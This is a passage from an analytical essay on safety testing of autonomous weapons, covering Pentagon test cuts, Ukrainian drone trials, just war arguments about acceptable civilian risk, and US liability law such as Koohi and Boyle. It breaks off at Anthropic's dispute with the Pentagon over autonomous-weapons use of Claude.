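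A June draft of the 2027 spending bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give the office $127.4 million, $15 million more than the Pentagon requested but 62% less than in 2026. Meanwhile, the Arms Control Association reports that a Senate committee wants the same office to check that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt.

The Pentagon also took the office's annual reports off its public website in July 2026, including reports that had been there for years. Readers now need a military access card, though many of the old reports were still online in August for anyone who had the exact address. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the official reason is that adversaries could use AI to assemble the details into profiles of American weaknesses. That risk is real, but it does not explain why the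 Pentagon couldn't publish a shorter version.

These changes make it easier for the American military to skip a required test of an autonomous weapon, and less likely that anyone outside the Pentagon would notice. No public evidence shows that the military has skipped one because of them.

### Testing at the front in Ukraine

Ukraine approves new weapons much faster than the Pentagon because it is fighting for survival. The defence ministry has simplified its procedure during the war and can approve a new drone in weeks. Brave1, a government body that supports defence start-ups, also invites foreign companies to test their weapons at the front. Under its Test in Ukraine scheme, a company sends the equipment, trains soldiers online and waits for their report.

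Combat trials are more realistic than any test on a range, because ordinary soldiers use the finished weapon while a real enemy jams it, hides from it and shoots at it. But these trials start only when the weapon goes to war, so the prediction that armies will field autonomous weapons before validating them has already come true in Ukraine. Some validation does follow, because Ukrainian units report faults and manufacturers often fix them quickly.

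The best-known success figures come from Bondar's (2025) CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Bondar reports that drones that can steer themselves when jamming cuts the radio link hit their targets in about 70 to 80% of attacks, compared with 10 to 20% for drones that can't. A unit may need one or two of the self-steering drones to destroy a target, instead of eight or nine of the others.

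That is a strong reason to field the software early, but it is not a safety record. An operator usually chooses the target before the software takes over, and a hit rate doesn't show whether the drones that missed struck something else. Matviyuk's figure for automatic targeting was much lower, at less than half of the targets, and it also leaves out attacks on the wrong object.

Ukraine could probably count mistaken drone strikes better than most countries, because its officials have a large archive of strike videos. Drone units upload the videos to earn points, which they can exchange for more equipment. But a unit gets no points when a drone hits a farmhouse by mistake, so it has little reason to upload that video.

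The risk also depends on where the drones are tried out. Most civilians have left the strip along the front where Ukrainian units try out new drones, and the soldiers who remain have at least some idea of the danger. The Russian drones that attacked the gas station in Zaporizhzhia were flying over a large city. Both armies are learning from real attacks, but an error in recognising targets is far more likely to kill a civilian in a city than along the front.

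### Collisions off California

The US Navy had trouble with its autonomous boats in 2025, before any of them had fought. Reuters reported in August that one boat had stalled during a test off California the previous month. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second boat hit the stalled boat, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks before the collision, another autonomous boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the sea, but rescuers got him out without serious injury.

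A person familiar with both incidents blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' systems and another company's control software. Each part may have worked by itself, but testers had to put the boats in the water together to see what the combination would do.

These accidents can support either side. The Navy discovered the faults in a test, and the Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, a supplier of the control software. But the Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which built one of the boats that collided and was producing dozens of them a month. Buying so many boats makes it more expensive to act on a bad test result, and gives officials a reason to keep the boats and hope that the next software update will work.

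### When armed forces insist on proof

Soldiers can refuse to rely on a weapon even after their government has bought it. The US Army sent three armed ground robots called SWORDS to Iraq in 2007. Soldiers controlled the guns remotely. Commanders kept the robots in fixed positions and apparently never had them fire in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, in 2024 because the drones crashed and missed their targets.

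This is a useful check on weapons that obviously fail, but it works less well for rare errors. A soldier who has launched 50 drones successfully will probably trust the next one, even though, by the rule of three, those 50 launches cannot rule out an error rate of 6%.

Even an armed force that badly needs a weapon to work may neglect to test it. Before the Second World War, the US Navy almost never fired its Mark 14 torpedo with a live warhead, partly to save money. In combat the torpedo ran too deep, its magnetic exploder often went off too early or not at all, and its contact exploder tended to break when the torpedo hit a ship squarely. Submarine crews complained, but the officials responsible for torpedoes often blamed them. The Navy took until late 1943 to correct all three faults.

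The US Navy has also produced one of the best examples of strict military safety. In April 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a test dive with 129 people on board. The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a program that covers the parts of a submarine that keep water out and allow it to surface in an emergency. Workers must show objective evidence, such as a test result or an inspection record, that each critical part meets its requirements. Without that evidence, the Navy does not certify the submarine, even if everyone is confident that the part is sound.

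The program manager controls the money and the schedule but can't relax a technical requirement alone. Separate engineers have authority over the requirements, and independent auditors check that everyone follows the rules. Hegseth's board, by contrast, exists to remove requirements that slow a project down.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. It has lost one since, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Other improvements in submarine design and training must have helped, but a change of that size is hard to explain without SUBSAFE.

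SUBSAFE shows that armed forces do not always put speed before safety. But it protects the Navy's own sailors from a danger that engineers understand well, on a vessel whose hull does not change every month. The Navy created it only after a disaster that nobody could hide. None of these conditions holds for an autonomous drone that kills foreign civilians, and its software may have changed by the time investigators reach the site.

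### Whether AI is weakening older standards

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the race for military AI is replacing limits on risk that engineers and governments developed during the Cold War. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought technical experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people.

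According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies now make both judgements. The companies cite competition with China as a reason to accept more risk, and they borrow terms such as "safety case" from engineering but demand less evidence. Khlaaf and West add that this could leave the United States weaker, because an enemy can exploit flaws in systems that armed forces adopt too quickly.

The January memo, which came after the paper, fits its argument well. Hegseth described military AI as a race and used that to justify accepting more risk. Elected representatives did not set that level of risk, and he did not express it as a number that anyone could check.

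However, the older standards were less strict than Khlaaf and West suggest. The M16 reached troops in Vietnam with known faults, decades before competition over AI. MIL-STD-882, which they cite as an example of established military practice, lets a senior official accept a High risk, so it never set a firm limit. When Hegseth cut the test office, he cited efficiency and savings, and the cuts affected testing of aircraft and missiles as well as AI.

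Their paper also deals mainly with foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots. The software that runs on a cheap Nvidia computer and looks for propane tanks has a much narrower task. Engineers can test it more thoroughly than a general-purpose model, but they still can't predict everything it will mistake for a propane tank.

Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a safety standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This goes too far for a weapon that replaces a human crew. If autonomous drones hit the wrong object half as often as remotely piloted ones, in the same places and with similar consequences, an army that refused to use them would kill more people by mistake. But their warning about unfamiliar failures still applies, because the average error rate from last year's attacks may not reveal a flaw that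 every drone in the fleet shares and that the enemy has not yet discovered.

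## Whether war justifies accepting more risk from machines

It may not be wrong for armed forces to field autonomous weapons before validating them. Some people argue that war changes how much risk is reasonable. They usually combine four claims: waiting also leads to deaths, soldiers accept risks that car passengers don't, human soldiers would do the fighting if robots didn't, and a country's survival may be at stake. These claims differ in who gains from the weapon, who bears the risk and who agreed to it.

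### Who gains and who bears the risk

If a weapon would save lives, delaying its use means more people die. Suppose attack drones kill 30 people a month in a city, and a new autonomous interceptor would halve that number. If the city waited for a six-month trial, 90 more people would die. If there is a 10% chance that the interceptor has a flaw that would kill 100 residents before anyone switched it off, skipping the trial would cause 10 deaths on average. The city should probably use the interceptor now. Nobody asked the residents individually, but they have good reason to agree because they gain from the weapon as well as bear its risk.

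The imaginary artillery-hunting drone might save just as many lives, but they would be those of the brigade's soldiers, while the risk would fall on farmers across the front line. The farmers gain nothing from its early use, and nobody represents them when the army decides.

The claim about soldiers is true but incomplete. A volunteer knows that the job is dangerous and may reasonably accept imperfect equipment, especially if commanders are honest about its faults. A conscript had less choice. But a soldier can consent only for himself. McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, draws the opposite conclusion from the soldier's job, comparing soldiers with police officers and firefighters, whose work requires them to take risks so that other people don't have to.

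Car passengers are also the wrong comparison for civilians near a battlefield, who bear the risk from the machines without the benefit of using them. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016), which defends some autonomous weapons, includes a thought experiment set in the world of *The Wind in the Willows*, with cars that only Toads own. Rats, Badgers and Moles always walk, so, like the civilians, they are exposed to the danger but never get a ride.

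Of the four claims, only the third, that people would otherwise do the fighting, identifies much benefit to the other side's civilians. Soldiers shoot the wrong people too, out of fear, exhaustion or anger. If robots do so less often, those civilians are safer. However, this assumes the war would happen either way. If a government starts a war because robots let it fight without losing soldiers, those civilians would otherwise have been at peace. Simpson and Müller call this objection serious and leave it unresolved.

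When a country's survival is at stake, its citizens have the most to gain from using an autonomous weapon. The people at risk are those who live where the weapon is used. They are often the country's own citizens if it is defending its territory, but another country's citizens if it is invading.

### A bridge and a malaria drug

Simpson and Müller argue within just war theory, a tradition of thought about when and how it is right to fight. They accept that an army cannot justify killing an innocent person simply by showing that more people survive overall. They still think some deaths from robots' mistakes could be permissible, and their first example is a bridge.

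Engineers must make a bridge reliable enough, an inspector must check their work, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If a bridge with a 5-ton limit collapses because somebody drives a 7-ton lorry over it, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineers put too much sand in the concrete, they are responsible, and the inspector probably is too. But if it collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

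The bridge's tolerance level is how reliable it must be. It depends on the cost of making the bridge stronger, the value of having it, the harm a collapse would do, and who would suffer that harm. Some tolerance levels are strict, meaning no failure is acceptable.

Their other example is mefloquine, a malaria drug that can cause hallucinations. Suppose hallucinations are acceptable in no more than 1 in 1,000 patients. Andy takes the drug and hallucinates. His case alone cannot show whether the drug meets that standard, because that depends on how many other people took it and how many of them hallucinated. If the rate is low enough, the company may owe Andy compensation, but it is not to blame for selling him the drug.

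As with the drug, when an autonomous drone kills a farmer by mistake, his death does not show whether such drones make mistakes more often than is permissible. Only a safety record can show that, so an army without one has no basis for claiming that the death was a permissible accident. Simpson and Müller, who sum up their position as "Regulate; don't ban," also want governments to license these weapons only after thorough testing and inspection.

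### Spreading a risk fairly

One could object that the tolerance level for such weapons should be strict, because the civilians did not agree to the risk and the army created it to protect its own soldiers. Simpson and Müller take this objection seriously because they accept the philosopher James Lenman's principle that people who impose a risk must take reasonable precautions for the sake of each person affected and must be able to justify the risk to each of them.

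To see what this allows, they start with 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and compare four policies:

| Policy | Each person's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
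| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves nine more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. They could fairly object that the government was sacrificing them for everyone else. Policy G is unequal too, but everyone is safer than if the government did nothing, and the unluckier half are no worse off than under E. Policy H saves as many lives as G and is fairer because it treats everyone alike.

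Simpson and Müller think that good robots would resemble policy G. The soldiers who stay at home face no risk in combat, and the other side's civilians face less than they would from human soldiers. Nothing like policy H is available, because an army cannot share its soldiers' new safety with those civilians. Let r1 be the civilians' risk of unjust death when only people fight, and r2 their risk when the force includes robots. The robots must then meet two conditions, and the stricter one sets the tolerance level:

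- r2 must be lower than r1.
- r2 must be as low as is technologically feasible.

If r2 is higher than r1, the robots resemble policy F, and the army must not use them.

The argument is persuasive, but an average can make policy F look like policy G. Suppose 90,000 people live in scattered villages and 10,000 in a market town, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in an all-human campaign. Robots would halve the villagers' risk but double the townspeople's, because they make more mistakes in crowds. Expected deaths would fall from 90 to 45 in the villages and rise from 10 to 20 in the town, so the total would fall from 100 to 65. The townspeople could still make the same complaint as the million people in policy F. The army should therefore use the robots only around the villages, and it can know this only if it records errors separately for each kind of place.

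### Fifty soldiers and five civilians

The case is harder when robots protect soldiers but endanger civilians more. Suppose an army can take an enemy-held town with infantry or with robots. If it sends the robots, it expects 50 fewer deaths among its soldiers and five more among civilians, or 45 fewer in total. Simpson and Müller's first condition still forbids the robots, because the risk to civilians is higher with robots (r2) than with infantry (r1).

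The Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and Major General Amos Yadlin gave soldiers' safety more weight in their work on fighting terrorism. They argued that a soldier is "a citizen in uniform", often a conscript, and that the state needs a compelling reason to risk his life. Luban (2011) explains in *Risk Taking and Force Protection* that they ranked the safety of soldiers below that of civilians whom the state controls or governs, but above that of civilians in territory outside its control. On this view, the army could probably send the robots if it first did what it could to spare civilians without endangering its soldiers.

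In a 2009 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin denied that they put "our" soldiers before "their" civilians. They said the priority depends on who controls the territory, whatever the residents' nationality. This distinction makes little practical difference for a town that an army is still attacking.

The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer argued against Kasher and Yadlin. Rocker (2009), in *Bombing civilians*, quotes their rule that an army should take as much care around the other side's civilians as around its own citizens. Margalit and Walzer imagined that Hezbollah had captured an Israeli kibbutz, and that the people trapped inside might be Israelis, foreign supporters of Israel, foreign protesters against it, or Lebanese villagers. They thought Israeli soldiers should take the same risks to spare them in every case. Kasher and Yadlin pointed to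 the more than 150,000 warning calls Israel had made during its 2008–2009 war in Gaza. Margalit and Walzer replied that some people never leave, because they are old, sick or caring for someone who is, so soldiers have to find out who is still there.

Their rule is a good test of sincerity. It forbids an army that would send infantry to a town full of its own citizens from sending the more dangerous robots to a foreign town. But the rule does not determine which to send if the army would make the same choice in both towns.

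McMahan rejects the idea that soldiers may generally put their own safety before that of civilians. He relies on the duties of a soldier's job and on the difference between killing and letting die. If the army sends the robots instead of infantry, it kills five more civilians to avoid letting the enemy kill 50 more soldiers. He condemns NATO's 1999 air campaign in Kosovo for this reason. Pilots flew high to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and NATO lost nobody in combat, but it killed more civilians than it would have by accepting more risk.

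However, his view is more permissive about the robots than Simpson and Müller's. He thinks defenders may sometimes harm bystanders if doing so prevents much greater harm, and 50 deaths are ten times as many as five. He also thinks people whom an attack would rescue can fairly bear some of its risk. If a government is about to execute 50 of 100 prisoners at random, a rescue that kills five of the 100 raises each prisoner's chance of survival from 50% to 95%. The residents of an occupied town may be in a similar position, but villagers in the enemy's own country usually aren't. These arguments don't apply to an army fighting an unjust war.

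Luban offers a way to put numbers on the trade. His risk transfer ratio is the risk that a tactic adds for civilians, divided by the risk it removes for soldiers. Counting deaths gives

5 ÷ 50 = 0.1

But Luban's own example compares the risks to individuals. Suppose the army's force has 10,000 soldiers, and 500 civilians remain in the town. Each soldier's risk falls by 50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5%, and each civilian's rises by 5 ÷ 500 = 1%. The ratio is now

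1% ÷ 0.5% = 2

He argues that soldiers treat their own lives as more valuable than civilians' lives if they add more risk to civilians than they remove from themselves. He also thinks soldiers must sometimes accept a larger risk to spare civilians a smaller one, because the danger comes from the soldiers' own weapons. The robots might therefore be acceptable if the army counts total deaths but not if it compares the risks to individuals, and an army that reports only the total number of lives saved hides this difference.

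The army may not have to make this choice. The 50 soldiers survive because they are not in the town, and that does not require the robots to shoot quickly. The army could program the robots to move closer, look again, and hold fire when unsure. It would lose more of them, but a robot is not a citizen in uniform, so Kasher and Yadlin's argument gives no reason to protect it. If the army lost 40 more robots at $100,000 each, it would be paying $4 million to avoid five deaths. Simpson and Müller's second condition seems to require this. The army would face the hard choice only if cautious robots would lose the battle and the infantry would have to go in after all.

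### Who answers for a wrongful death

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, would object to autonomous weapons even if their error rate were low. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. But the aircraft's designers built a machine that learns and acts unpredictably, the commander never ordered the attack, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone to bear responsibility for each death, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why the person was killed. He concludes that using a weapon is wrong if nobody can bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.

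Simpson and Müller answer by comparing the machine to a child soldier. A child may be too young to bear full responsibility for a killing, but the adults who armed him are not. In the same way, commanders and politicians who send out an incompetent machine are responsible for what it does. This is a good reply when the deployment is reckless. But Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for a rare error by a well-tested weapon, just as nobody may be to blame when an extraordinary flood destroys a well-built bridge.

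Sparrow's aircraft also has reasons of its own, unlike software that looks for propane tanks. With current weapons, a more practical danger is that investigators can't tell which of several people is to blame. They need records of the test results, the software the drone was running, and where the commander told it to search. Without those records, the designer and the commander can blame each other.

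Some objections to autonomous weapons do not depend on their safety records. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, accepts that these weapons might choose targets well enough in narrow settings, but argues that killing people this way still fails to respect their humanity. A response with nearly the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that widely accepted weapons are no different. Simpson and Müller expect people's horror of autonomous weapons to fade with familiarity, as their reluctance to use supermarket self-checkouts did. But shoppers got used to self-checkouts by using them, so their experience is weak evidence of how people would feel about being targeted by an autonomous weapon.

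### Whether robots will err less than soldiers

Simpson and Müller's defence depends on whether r2 will be lower than r1, which they call a "deep and difficult question". They cite the roboticists Ronald Arkin, who expects robots to do better than soldiers, and Noel Sharkey, who expects them to do worse.

According to Sparrow, Arkin argues that robots can take more risks to confirm a target, will have better sensors, will combine information faster, and will feel no fear or anger. They also need not share the biases that make people see what they expect to see. Critics reply that a robot would have to distinguish a rifle from a folded umbrella while both the robot and the person carrying it were moving. Even then, the robot might not understand the situation. For example, men in some places carry rifles as a matter of honour, and an old tank may be in a playground for children to climb on.

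Arkin's point about taking risks is the most convincing, because it requires only an army willing to lose robots. But not every robot can use this advantage, since a one-way drone with a nearly empty battery has little time to check its target again.

Recent figures do not settle the disagreement, because they do not measure how often people and machines attack the wrong person. Machines had better hit rates than people in Ukraine, but human analysts did better than Maven in the Pentagon's figures.

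Simpson and Müller predicted that within about a decade, robots might be able to distinguish armoured vehicles and artillery from other vehicles, and they suggested eastern Ukraine as a suitable place to use them. Ten years later, Ukrainian drones carry software that recognises targets, but camouflage often defeats it. Simpson and Müller expected camouflage and thought it would not undermine their case. They were right about camouflage that hides a gun, because the robot then attacks nothing, but wrong about cases where the enemy disguises a farm lorry as a gun, because the robot may then attack other farm lorries as well.

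A proper comparison needs the error rate of human crews on similar missions in the same places, much as Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities. It also needs a lot of attacks. Suppose human crews make 8 mistakes in 1,000 attacks and autonomous drones make 5. The drones seem to be almost 40% better, but a difference of three is smaller than the standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance:

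√(8 + 5) ≈ 3.6

If the true error rates were 0.8% and 0.5%, the army would need about

7.84 × (0.008 + 0.005) ÷ 0.003² ≈ 11,000

attacks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. (The 7.84 comes from those two percentages.)

Comparing error rates per attack could mislead, even if the rates are accurate. Suppose autonomous drones make half as many mistakes per attack as crews do, but are so cheap that the army launches three times as many attacks. If each mistake does the same harm, civilians face 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times the risk. Simpson and Müller define r1 and r2 by the army's operations as a whole, so these drones would fail their test.

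The human baseline can also be too low. If an army's soldiers often shot prisoners, a robot that shot half as many would be an improvement, but nobody should approve it. Sparrow objects that Arkin's standard judges weapons essentially by their consequences. The second condition partly meets this objection, because the army could build a robot that shot even fewer prisoners.

People who defend autonomous weapons as safer than soldiers therefore need a safety record more than their opponents do. Sparrow's argument about responsibility doesn't depend on one, but the claim that robots protect civilians is only a forecast until someone measures the error rates of both robots and soldiers.

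### Less proof in an emergency

An emergency could change how much harm an army accepts, or how sure it must be before acting. The second change is easier to justify. If an army settled for 80% confidence instead of 95%, the required trial would shrink from 3,000 attacks without an error to about 1,600, and at 50% confidence to about 700. The army would still aim for the same error rate, but it would more often approve drones that exceed it.

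Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would treat missing evidence as a reason for more caution. They rate a risk by its severity and likelihood, then adjust the likelihood for the quality of the evidence. If testers think a drone is unlikely to attack the wrong target but have only weak evidence, that risk may be rated the same as a more likely one backed by strong evidence. In their sample table, moving up one step in likelihood changes the rating of a major harm from low to high.

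The principle is sound, but the table is too coarse for weapons. Its lowest likelihood band runs from 0 to 20%, so it would not distinguish a drone that errs in 1 attack in 1,000 from one that errs in 1 in 10. Blanchard and colleagues present the table only as a starting point.

One proposed formula weighs the risk against the military benefit. It multiplies the damage to one principle, such as sparing civilians, by that principle's importance, then divides the result by the benefit to the competing principle multiplied by that principle's importance. If both principles matter equally, the damage scores 4 and the benefit scores 2, the result is 4 ÷ 2 = 2, which favours protecting civilians. If an invasion raises the benefit to 4, the result is 1 and the two sides balance.

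Blanchard and colleagues don't assign any numbers, because the numbers could seem arbitrary. They want a forum that represents the people affected to decide how much risk is tolerable, though they admit that it is hard to say who belongs to an international community for this purpose. Without such a forum, a defence ministry could score both the risk and the benefit itself, and justify almost anything by raising the benefit score.

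Philosophers disagree about how much harm to civilians an emergency can justify. Walzer argued that in a "supreme emergency" even deliberate attacks on civilians might be permissible. His main example was Britain's bombing of German cities when it seemed to have no other way to avoid defeat by the Nazis, though he thought this excuse stopped applying well before the bombing ended. McMahan is stricter and thinks a state must accept defeat if it can avoid it only by doing impermissible harm to foreign civilians. He does allow an army to protect its soldiers in ways that do some harm to civilians when it needs those soldiers to win a just war, but that reason would equally justify harming its own civilians.

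McMahan also points out that soldiers on the unjust side almost always believe their cause is just. If each government could declare its own emergency, both sides in most wars would do so. An exception should therefore expire unless someone outside the armed forces renews it, and should cover only places where the need is urgent.

Ukraine has about as strong a case for accepting more risk from autonomous weapons as any country could. It is defending itself against an invasion, and it tries out many new drones along a front that most civilians have left. The emergency is a reason to shorten the trials before first use, but a much weaker reason not to count mistakes afterwards, because counting them does not delay the weapon's use.

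### Buying weapons in peacetime

The same reasoning gives a different answer before a war. If nobody is attacking the city with the new interceptor, and there is a 1% chance of war in the next six months, the trial would lead to at most 0.9 deaths on average (1% of 90). Finding the flaw is also worth less, because the city may never use the interceptor. If there is a 20% chance that it eventually will, the trial would save 2 lives on average (20% of 10). The trial is therefore worthwhile in peacetime, although it was not during the war.

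A government might reply that it must have weapons ready before a war starts, and that having them may deter an attack. These are good reasons to begin testing early, but they justify skipping tests only if an attack is likely very soon.

*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that states have moral duties while they prepare to fight. Before deploying a weapon that uses AI, a state must test it rigorously and check that it can comply with international law. The tests should compare the weapon with the alternatives, including a person doing the same task, and continue throughout the weapon's life. The article also recommends fielding such weapons gradually, as hospitals give junior doctors more responsibility with experience. An army might first let a drone hunt artillery on empty steppe, and allow it near villages only after it has performed well there.

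The other duty concerns rival states. If one country's new weapons frighten another, the second may rush its own into service without proper tests, which makes both less safe. AI makes this worse because inspectors cannot see a weapon's software from outside. The article therefore advises governments not to talk of an "AI arms race" or boast of a decisive advantage. Hegseth's January 2026 memo, by contrast, described military AI as a race.

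Governments can also reassure each other by explaining how they test such weapons while keeping the technical details secret. A rival may use what it learns to build better weapons, and according to the article, each state must weigh that risk against the danger of facing unreliable weapons. General information about test procedures gives away much less than a list of a drone's weaknesses.

Peacetime is also the best time to measure how often human crews choose the wrong target. An army can hide decoys and imitation civilian vehicles on a training range and record its crews' errors. Exercises are less frightening than combat, so crews will probably make fewer mistakes than they would in war. But if the army runs its robots through the same exercises, it can at least compare the two error rates before deciding which to send.

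## Who has the power to demand a safety record

An army that measures how often its drones attack the wrong target can keep the result to itself. A driverless-car company would find this harder, because regulators can make it report crashes, judges can order it to hand over documents, insurers can refuse to cover it, and customers can go elsewhere. Most of these groups have much less power over a weapon.

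### Regulators

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. They cover risk management, accuracy, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. But Article 2 excludes AI that is sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act would therefore not cover the software in the imaginary artillery-hunting drone.

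The legislators gave two main reasons for the exclusion: the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is a more suitable framework for the use of force. The exclusion depends on the software's purpose, so a company that sells the same recognition software to the police and to an army must still follow the rules for the police version. The paperwork for that version might reveal a general weakness, such as poor recognition at night, but would contain nothing about attacks.

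The United States has no civilian regulator for weapons like the road-safety agency that collects crash reports.

### Soldiers who sue

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, so an injured person who sues a company can obtain test results it never meant to publish. But nobody can sue the federal government without its consent. Congress gave that consent for many kinds of negligence in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, though the courts have limited soldiers' ability to sue under it.

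In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that members of the armed forces cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. The ruling decided three cases, including one in which a soldier died in a barracks fire and another in which an Army surgeon left a towel 30 inches long inside a patient. If a robot sentry shot a returning patrol, the survivors could claim military benefits but could not sue the Army for negligence.

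They might sue the manufacturer instead. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter pilot who had drowned after a crash argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward. As Justice Thomas restated the rule in the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a manufacturer can block such a claim if it meets three conditions:

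- The government approved precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The manufacturer warned the government about the dangers they entailed.

This defence still works. Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal of Marine Helicopter Crash Suit* describes how it defeated claims over a Marine Osprey whose engine failed after taking in sand.

The government contractor defence may work less well for autonomous weapons. The court in *Boyle* gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity, so the manufacturer remains answerable for how it builds the machine. A contract that requires a drone to recognise 95 of every 100 guns, and leaves the training to the company, resembles that order. Nobody can specify precisely what a drone's software will learn from its training images.

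The third condition gives companies a reason to tell the government about dangers, but *Boyle* requires them to warn only of dangers they know about. A company that never checked whether the drone's targets included harvesters would therefore have nothing to report.

### Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a computerised air-defence system, but the crew, not the system, decided to fire. Relatives of some of the dead sued the US government and several companies involved in building Aegis. A federal appeals court ruled against them in *Koohi v. United States* (Reinhardt, 1992).

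Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking each other's oil shipments. The US Navy, which was protecting Kuwaiti tankers registered under the American flag, had already fought Iranian forces several times. That morning the Vincennes sent a helicopter to investigate Iranian gunboats. After the helicopter reportedly came under fire, the ship entered Iranian waters and fired on the boats. Minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Vincennes crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter.

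The relatives argued that the crew had been negligent and that defects in Aegis had contributed to the mistake. The defendants replied that courts should not judge the matter. Judge Reinhardt disagreed, reasoning that American courts had reviewed wartime military decisions before and that awarding damages would not require a judge to direct the Navy.

But the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise from combat "during time of war". Congress had not declared war on Iran, but Reinhardt held that a significant armed conflict was enough. He gave three reasons for the exclusion. Congress did not want troops to hesitate in battle for fear of lawsuits. War harms so many innocent people that it would make little sense to compensate only those hurt by negligence. And few Americans would want to punish their own troops for mistakes made while defending themselves. The exclusion applied whether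 or not the crew had been careful, and whether the missiles were "smart" or dumb.

The companies had no immunity of their own. Reinhardt nevertheless held that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the armed forces direct force against, and that allowing suits against the manufacturers would create the duty Congress had ruled out. The claims therefore failed before any court had examined whether Aegis was defective. A second judge, Andrew Kleinfeld, agreed with the result but thought courts had no power to judge such a decision.

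The argument that fear of lawsuits would cause hesitation is convincing for a sailor with minutes to decide, but much less so for an engineer who tests software in an office years earlier. That fear might make the engineer more careful without slowing anyone in battle. The government could reply that it would pay for those lawsuits through higher prices, and that some companies would stop making weapons.

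The relatives did learn something about Aegis, from a censored Navy report that the Pentagon published rather than from their lawsuit. The Navy's investigators had the ship's recordings, which showed that the airliner was climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. In 1996 the United States settled a case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians on board without accepting legal liability.

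### A narrower shield for contractors

In April 2026 the Supreme Court made it easier to sue some military contractors. Winston Hencely, an American soldier, had confronted a suicide bomber at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan in 2016 and suffered permanent brain injuries. The bomber worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, a logistics company. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him as instructed and had let him check out tools he used to build the bomb.

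A lower court had blocked Hencely's lawsuit because it arose from combat. The justices let it continue by six votes to three. They held that contractors deserve protection when they carry out the military's decisions, but Fluor had allegedly disobeyed those decisions.

Suppose a drone company secretly supplied software that had failed the test in its contract, and a drone then attacked a friendly patrol. The wounded soldiers would now have a better chance of suing the company. A farmer's family across the front line would still face the rule from *Koohi*, which the majority did not discuss. The family could argue that the company, like Fluor, had departed from the military's instructions, but no court has settled whether that is enough.

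Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, warned that Fluor might demand sensitive government documents and question commanders to shift the blame to the military. Such demands and questioning would burden the armed forces, but in a lawsuit over a drone they could also reveal hidden test results.

The ruling may also give insurers more influence. According to the website Legis1, contractors could face higher insurance costs. An insurer that expected lawsuits over a drone could ask for its failure data before setting a price. But an insurer has no reason to ask if it won't have to cover the losses. The government generally pays for its own losses instead of buying insurance, and the Pentagon can agree to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work.

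### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Suppliers can refuse to sell. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons, and the government tried to drive it out of defence work.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms had always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy then required "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

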